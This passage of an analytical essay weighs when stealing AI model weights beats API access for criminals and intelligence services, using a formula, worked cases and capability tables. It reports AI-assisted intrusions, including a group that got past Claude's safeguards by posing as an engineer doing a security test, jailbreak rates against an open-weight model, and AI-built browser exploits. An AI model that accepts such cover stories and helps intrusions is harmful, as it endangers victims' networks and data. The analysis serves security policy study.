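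Lee, who works on technology and geopolitics in Asia at the Institute for Security and Technology, thinks attacks that use Chinese models are harder to trace and stop than those that use Claude or GPT, because Chinese developers don't report how criminals and hackers use their products. He cites both TeamT5's finding and an attack on Taiwan's government in early July. Over four days, a system of up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. It then targeted the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Dream, the Israeli security company that described the attack, couldn't determine which model the agents used.

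Lee's argument covers both hackers who use DeepSeek's own API and hackers who run its weights on a private machine. DeepSeek can log API use, and the Chinese state can ask for the log, but Taiwan and the United States are unlikely to see it. When a hacker runs the weights privately, no provider has a log at all. This difference would matter a great deal to a Chinese dissident or a foreign spy, because the Chinese state could obtain DeepSeek's log, but it may matter little to Chinese state hackers. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, which Lawfare quoted in early 2025, also requires organisations to protect any "national intelligence work secrets" they learn of, so a domestic provider is legally bound to keep quiet.

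Investigations are harder without the provider's log, but still possible. TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs from the hackers' operations, and victims can still examine what happened on their networks. But investigators lose the provider's records, which are often the only ones that connect several victims to the same user. In the September 2025 campaign, Anthropic could warn organisations that hadn't noticed anything, which nobody could have done if the hackers had used a private copy.

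### Why state-linked hackers still query American models

State-linked hackers keep using American companies' models even though the companies log that use, which is odd if unobserved use is so valuable. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that dozens of hacking groups in more than 20 countries had used Google's Gemini in the previous year. Bloomberg's story has two newer examples.

In the first, a Chinese company that sells hacking tools was attacking a Western think tank. The hackers had copied an employee's database from Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and asked ChatGPT for help writing software to decrypt it. In the second, a group called Slime22 had already broken into a Taiwanese technology company and used Claude Code to move between its systems. It got past Claude's safeguards by posing as an engineer doing a security test.

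One possible explanation is that most of the questions aren't sensitive. This fits much of what the Journal described, such as looking for publicly known flaws, which thousands of honest security workers do every day. It may also fit the Signal case, because someone can ask how to decrypt a database without saying whose it is. It doesn't fit Slime22, whose requests would have given Claude data from inside a victim's network during the break-in.

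Convenience better explains why hackers use Claude Code and ChatGPT, which work immediately and are better at programming than anything most hackers can run themselves. A false name and a cover story also reduce the expected loss from a query log, though they don't remove it. A hacker who lives in China and never travels abroad has little reason to fear an American arrest warrant. For an operation that will be over in a month, it may be sensible to use the best tool and accept some risk of exposure.

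Some users are careless. The official's status reports gave away a whole programme of "cyber special operations", and the security company CyCraft learned of the tool seller's work from thousands of screenshots on a shared drive that anyone could open. But it is easy to blame carelessness after someone has been caught, and a user who took a reasonable risk can look much the same from outside.

The tool seller also had different incentives from its customers. It had about ten employees and charged 300,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $44,500 to $74,000) for its software. At least four hacking groups bought from it, including one that overlaps with Mustang Panda, which the US Justice Department says the Chinese government backs.

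Suppose that using ChatGPT saves such a company $2,000 of work on a job but carries a 1% chance of exposing a customer's operation. If exposure would cost the customer's agency $5 million, the agency's expected loss is $50,000, and it would forbid the use. The company might lose one $74,000 sale, an expected loss of $740, which is less than the $2,000 it saves. These numbers are invented, apart from the $74,000 price, but an agency that buys its hacking from small firms is likely to lose more from exposure than the firms do.

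Contractors and convenience together seem to explain the sensitive cases best, while low-sensitivity questions probably account for most of the volume. It is also plausible that some agencies keep all their serious work on private machines and so never appear in threat reports. Their absence isn't evidence of this, since an agency that doesn't use AI at all would be absent too. The Pentagon's private copies are better evidence of demand for private use, although its rules on classified information would have required isolation anyway.

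An agency with a stolen model could order its own staff to stop using outside services, but it would have more trouble with its contractors. They would keep using ChatGPT unless the agency shared the model with them, and sharing it would risk exposing a valuable secret, because these companies leave screenshots on public drives.

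## When a stolen copy is worth more than access: a worked comparison

Someone who steals a model avoids the refusals, bans and query logs that come with API access, but has to pay for the theft and for the machines that run the model. A simple formula helps show when the theft is worthwhile. The inputs in the two worked cases are all illustrative, because outsiders don't know what a gang's or an agency's use of a model is worth. The results show which inputs matter most but don't estimate what any real group would gain.

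### The formula

Suppose that private, unrestricted use of a model is worth v dollars a month when the model is new, and that this value shrinks at a steady monthly rate d as the model ages. Over T months, the use is worth

B = v(1 − e^(−dT))/d

With d at 0.1 and T at 12 months, B is about seven times v, and the monthly value halves roughly every seven months. B can't exceed v/d, however long the holder keeps the model. Here that limit equals ten months of use at the starting value.

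An API user loses a share f of the value B to refusals and to questions they don't dare ask. Each month they also pay p in fees, face b bans that cost c each to recover from, and have an expected loss of s from what the query log may reveal. Over T months, API access is therefore worth (1 − f)B − T(p + bc + s).

The holder of a stolen copy gets all of B but pays k a month to run the model, C to steal it, and D in expected loss if someone discovers the theft. The copy is worth B − Tk − C − D. It beats API access when

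fB + T(p + bc + s − k) > C + D

The left side is what the copy gains over API access before the thief pays for the theft.

| Input | Criminal group | Intelligence service |
|---|---|---|
| v, starting value of use | $50,000 a month | $10 million a month |
| f, share lost through the API | 30% | 60% |
| p, API fees | $5,000 a month | $50,000 a month |
| b, bans | Two a month | One every four months |
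| c, cost of each ban | $500 | $1 million |
| s, expected loss from logs | $2,000 a month | $3 million a month |
| k, cost of running a copy | $40,000 a month | $500,000 a month |
| C + D, theft and discovery | Zero, to favour theft | $60 million |

### A criminal group

For the criminals, B is about $349,000 over the year. With the weights, they would face no refusals and could ask the questions they hold back from the API, which gains them 30% of B, or $105,000. But they would pay $40,000 a month for machines instead of $8,000 a month for the API, an extra $384,000 over the year. The left side comes to about −$279,000, so they would be better off with API access even if somebody gave them the weights.

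The machines alone cost $480,000 a year, which is more than the use is worth, so the copy would lose money even if every provider refused to deal with the group. With the other inputs unchanged, the use would have to be worth about $183,000 a month before weights obtained for free were worth more than API access.

Owning the machines is expensive partly because they cost nearly as much idle as busy, while an API charges only for use. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that one long attempt at a simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens, cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. For $40,000 a month, a gang could buy about 470 such attempts, and few gangs have that much work for a model.

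A group that mainly wants privacy can run a smaller open-weight model. The research group Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less (*Open-weight models*).

### An intelligence service

The intelligence service's B is about $69.9 million. It gains $41.9 million because a stolen copy answers questions that the API would refuse or that the service would not risk asking there, and $33.6 million because running a copy costs less than the API's fees, bans and exposure. These gains total about $75.5 million, more than the $60 million cost of the theft and its possible discovery, so the theft is worthwhile for the service.

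This shows only that theft is better than API access, which on these inputs is worse for the service than using no model. API access would give the service $28 million of value and $39.6 million of costs, mostly from exposure. The stolen copy gains it only $3.9 million compared with using no model.

The service could also be more careful, which lowers s but raises f. Suppose it sends only harmless work, so that f rises to 80% and s falls to almost zero. API access is then worth $10.4 million, and theft no longer pays.

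Exposure cost is probably the hardest input to estimate. A 2% monthly chance of exposure and a loss of $150 million would give the $3 million used here, but an agency couldn't know either number with much confidence. If s were below about $1.7 million a month, the API would beat theft even without the extra care.

The cost of theft is nearly as uncertain. The $60 million could consist of $10 million for the operation, which is the top of RAND's budget for its OC4 class, plus an expected loss of $50 million from a 25% chance of losing $200 million if discovered. A thief who needed an OC5 operation might spend hundreds of millions before running the model, but an agency that already had a way into the developer's network would pay much less.

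### The open-weight alternative

An agency that wants private use can also download an open-weight model. It still needs machines, but it has no theft to pay for or hide. Suppose this model costs the same to run and delivers 80% of the stolen model's value. The stolen copy then adds only 0.2B, or about $14 million, in value, while the theft and its risks cost $60 million.

If use is worth $50 million a month instead of $10 million, the extra 20% is worth about $70 million, and theft pays again.

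| What the service does for a year | Worth if v is $10 million | Worth if v is $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the API for everything | −$11.7 million | $100.2 million |
| Uses the API only for harmless work | $10.4 million | $66.3 million |
| Runs a stolen copy | $3.9 million | $283.4 million |
| Runs an open-weight model privately | $49.9 million | $273.5 million |

Theft and access break even at about $43 million a month. Even at $50 million, theft beats access by less than $10 million, and this assumes that a more valuable model costs no more to steal. Its developer would probably guard it better, and the developer's government might react more strongly to losing it.

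Open-weight models also offer most of the freedom from refusals that a thief wants. Anthropic researchers tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), and reported that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells a competing product with stricter safeguards, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two other Chinese open-weight models.

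*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how one such model, GLM-5.3, identified flaws in Firefox from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. It then built attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 of computing each. A user only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files and steal saved passwords.

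### How quickly a model's advantage fades

The rate d has a large effect on these results, and 0.1 a month may be too low. The best evidence on how quickly a given level of ability becomes cheap is in Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of Epoch AI research. They found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47% a quarter on average. The decline was fastest just after a model first reached the score, at 66% a quarter, and had slowed to 32% a quarter two years later.

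Those figures convert to monthly rates of 0.21, 0.36 and 0.13. The table applies each rate to the intelligence service, with v at $10 million, and compares using a stolen copy with using no model.

| Monthly rate d | Time for the value to halve | Value of a year's use, B | Gain or loss from theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, the illustrative rate | 6.9 months | $69.9 million | $3.9 million gain |
| 0.13, two years after a score is first reached | 5.3 months | $60.8 million | $5.2 million loss |
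| 0.21, the average | 3.3 months | $43.8 million | $22.2 million loss |
| 0.36, at first | 1.9 months | $27.4 million | $38.6 million loss |

Theft loses money at all three measured rates, but a falling price is not quite the same as a falling value. If an agency uses a model to read intercepted letters, the letters stay just as informative when translation becomes cheaper for everyone else. The agency does have less reason to steal the model, because it can soon get the same ability in other ways. For that kind of work, d could well be below 0.1.

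Prices are probably a better guide when the user is competing with somebody. A fraudster's well-written messages lose their advantage as rivals send equally good ones, and a hacker's model becomes less useful as defenders get better models. Even in these cases, Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The other important input is the 80%. Most public measurements of the gap are in months, because it is easier to find when a closed model first reached a score than to estimate what the difference in scores is worth.

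*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship open-weight models had also been two to six months behind on release.

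This lag grows every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days are the time since then. Epoch AI, using its own measure, found similar average lags of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

The lag may be longer on tests that developers haven't seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated it at 8–10 months on private benchmarks and 4–6 months on public ones. Public benchmark scores can be inflated because developers train for the test or because its questions end up in the training data, so the private figure may be closer to what an agency would experience.

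Estimates for hacking are in the same range. AISI's July tests put two Chinese open-weight models 4–7 months behind closed ones, down from 6–10 months for most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found one of the same models comparable to a closed model four months older on hacking and to one six months older overall. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability and found GLM-5.3 still half a year behind.

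Turning these months into a share of the value is harder. The American and British institutes tested Kimi K3, the model before K3.1 Pro, for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's own published comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5. The programmer Simon Willison gave Artificial Analysis's scores for general ability in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

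| What the test measured | Open-weight model | Closed model | Open as a share of closed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | 95% | Willison |
| General ability, on an index for comparisons over time | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 337 | Claude Fable 5.2, 368 | 92% | Raschka |
| Building exploits, overall score | GLM-5.3, 54.4% | Mythos 5, 78.0% | 70% | Baptista and Chen |
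| Average steps completed in a 32-step network attack | Kimi K3, 17 | Leading American models, 28.5 | 60% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Attack-building tasks finished in six hours | GLM-5.3, 130 | Mythos 5, 247 | 53% | Baptista and Chen |
| Exploits that let an attacker run any code, in 41 tasks | Kimi K3, 0 | Leading American models, 20 | 0% | UK AISI and CAISI |

The share of a score that a model achieves doesn't measure the share of the value it delivers. A translation that is 95% as good may serve an analyst equally well, while a break-in that stops at step 17 may be worth nothing. Still, the table suggests that 80% is too low for office work and too high for the most demanding hacking. If the intelligence service mainly summarises documents and gets 95% of the value from an open-weight model, the stolen copy adds only $3.5 million. At v = $10 million, theft beats the open-weight model only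 if the open-weight model delivers less than about 14% of the value, which could happen if the service wanted the stolen model for one difficult task that the open-weight model couldn't do.

But such gaps can close quickly. The hacking results in the table date from July and August. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. A spy who stole Mythos 5 on its release in June would have had a lead of just under five months before anyone could download a rough equivalent.

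The worked case assumes that the open-weight model stays 20% behind for the whole year, which favors the thief. Suppose instead that the gap closes steadily over six months as developers publish better models. With v at $50 million and d at 0.1, the stolen copy then adds about $25 million instead of $70 million, and theft is again not worthwhile. Use would have to be worth roughly $121 million a month to justify the theft.

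A model may be most valuable to steal while its developer is still testing it, because the thief could get a longer lead than by stealing it after release. Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the public lag may understate how far ahead they are. However, fewer people outside the company would know that an unreleased model was worth stealing.

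### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts the cost of replacing a banned account, but not the extra harm when a provider or its government withdraws a model during a crisis, which a stolen copy would insure against. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a three-week cut-off at a time when use is worth $100 million a month, ten times the usual amount. The expected loss is then about $7 million a year.

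A stolen copy would prevent that loss, but an open-weight model delivering 80% of the value would prevent most of it, so the stolen copy would save only $1.4 million more. A cautious agency might pay much more than the expected loss to avoid losing its models in a war, but it could get most of that protection by keeping an open-weight copy and enough machines ready. Those machines would cost $6 million a year at the rate assumed here, unless the agency already used them for something else.

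This insurance loses value as the model ages. If developers stopped releasing strong open-weight models, an agency's latest download would become outdated, just as a stolen copy would. The agency would then have to steal a newer model or build one, so the insurance argument for theft is stronger for a state that expects open-weight releases to stop.

Faster AI research could be worth much more, even if a stolen model fell far short of the fivefold speed-up that Banerjee imagined. If it raised the output of a $100 million-a-month research programme by half, that alone could be worth $50 million a month. The formula also treats the value of use as fading, whereas research can help a country build its next model, which then helps with the one after that. The country would still need enough computing power to test the extra ideas.

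Some of that benefit might come from the break-in rather than the weights. Banerjee suspects that anyone capable of stealing the weights has probably taken many of the company's research secrets too. Those secrets could be useful for longer than the model.

A state may also steal a model to deny a rival the lead that comes from exclusive use. If only one country has a model that can find flaws in everyone's software, a country that steals it can look for the flaws in its own networks before the other side exploits them. Project Glasswing gave selected defenders a similar head start. According to Fasano and colleagues, these defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had comparable models. Countries outside the programme also benefited when software makers released fixes, but they couldn't use the model to search their own private systems.

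Finally, some results outlast the model that produced them. A spy who uses a stolen copy to find a software flaw can keep using the flaw after the model is outdated. If a flaw is worth $100,000 a month and lasts 6.9 years, the average in RAND's study, it is worth about $8.3 million in total. In the original case, where v is $10 million and the stolen copy adds $14 million, theft falls $46 million short of paying for itself, and six such flaws would make up the difference.

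But flaws probably don't last that long now that defenders search with AI too. If they lasted only a year on average, the thief would need 39 of them. Only flaws that an open-weight model would miss should count as a benefit of the theft, and these may be scarce. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) relays Z.ai's report that its model found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some about 40 years old.
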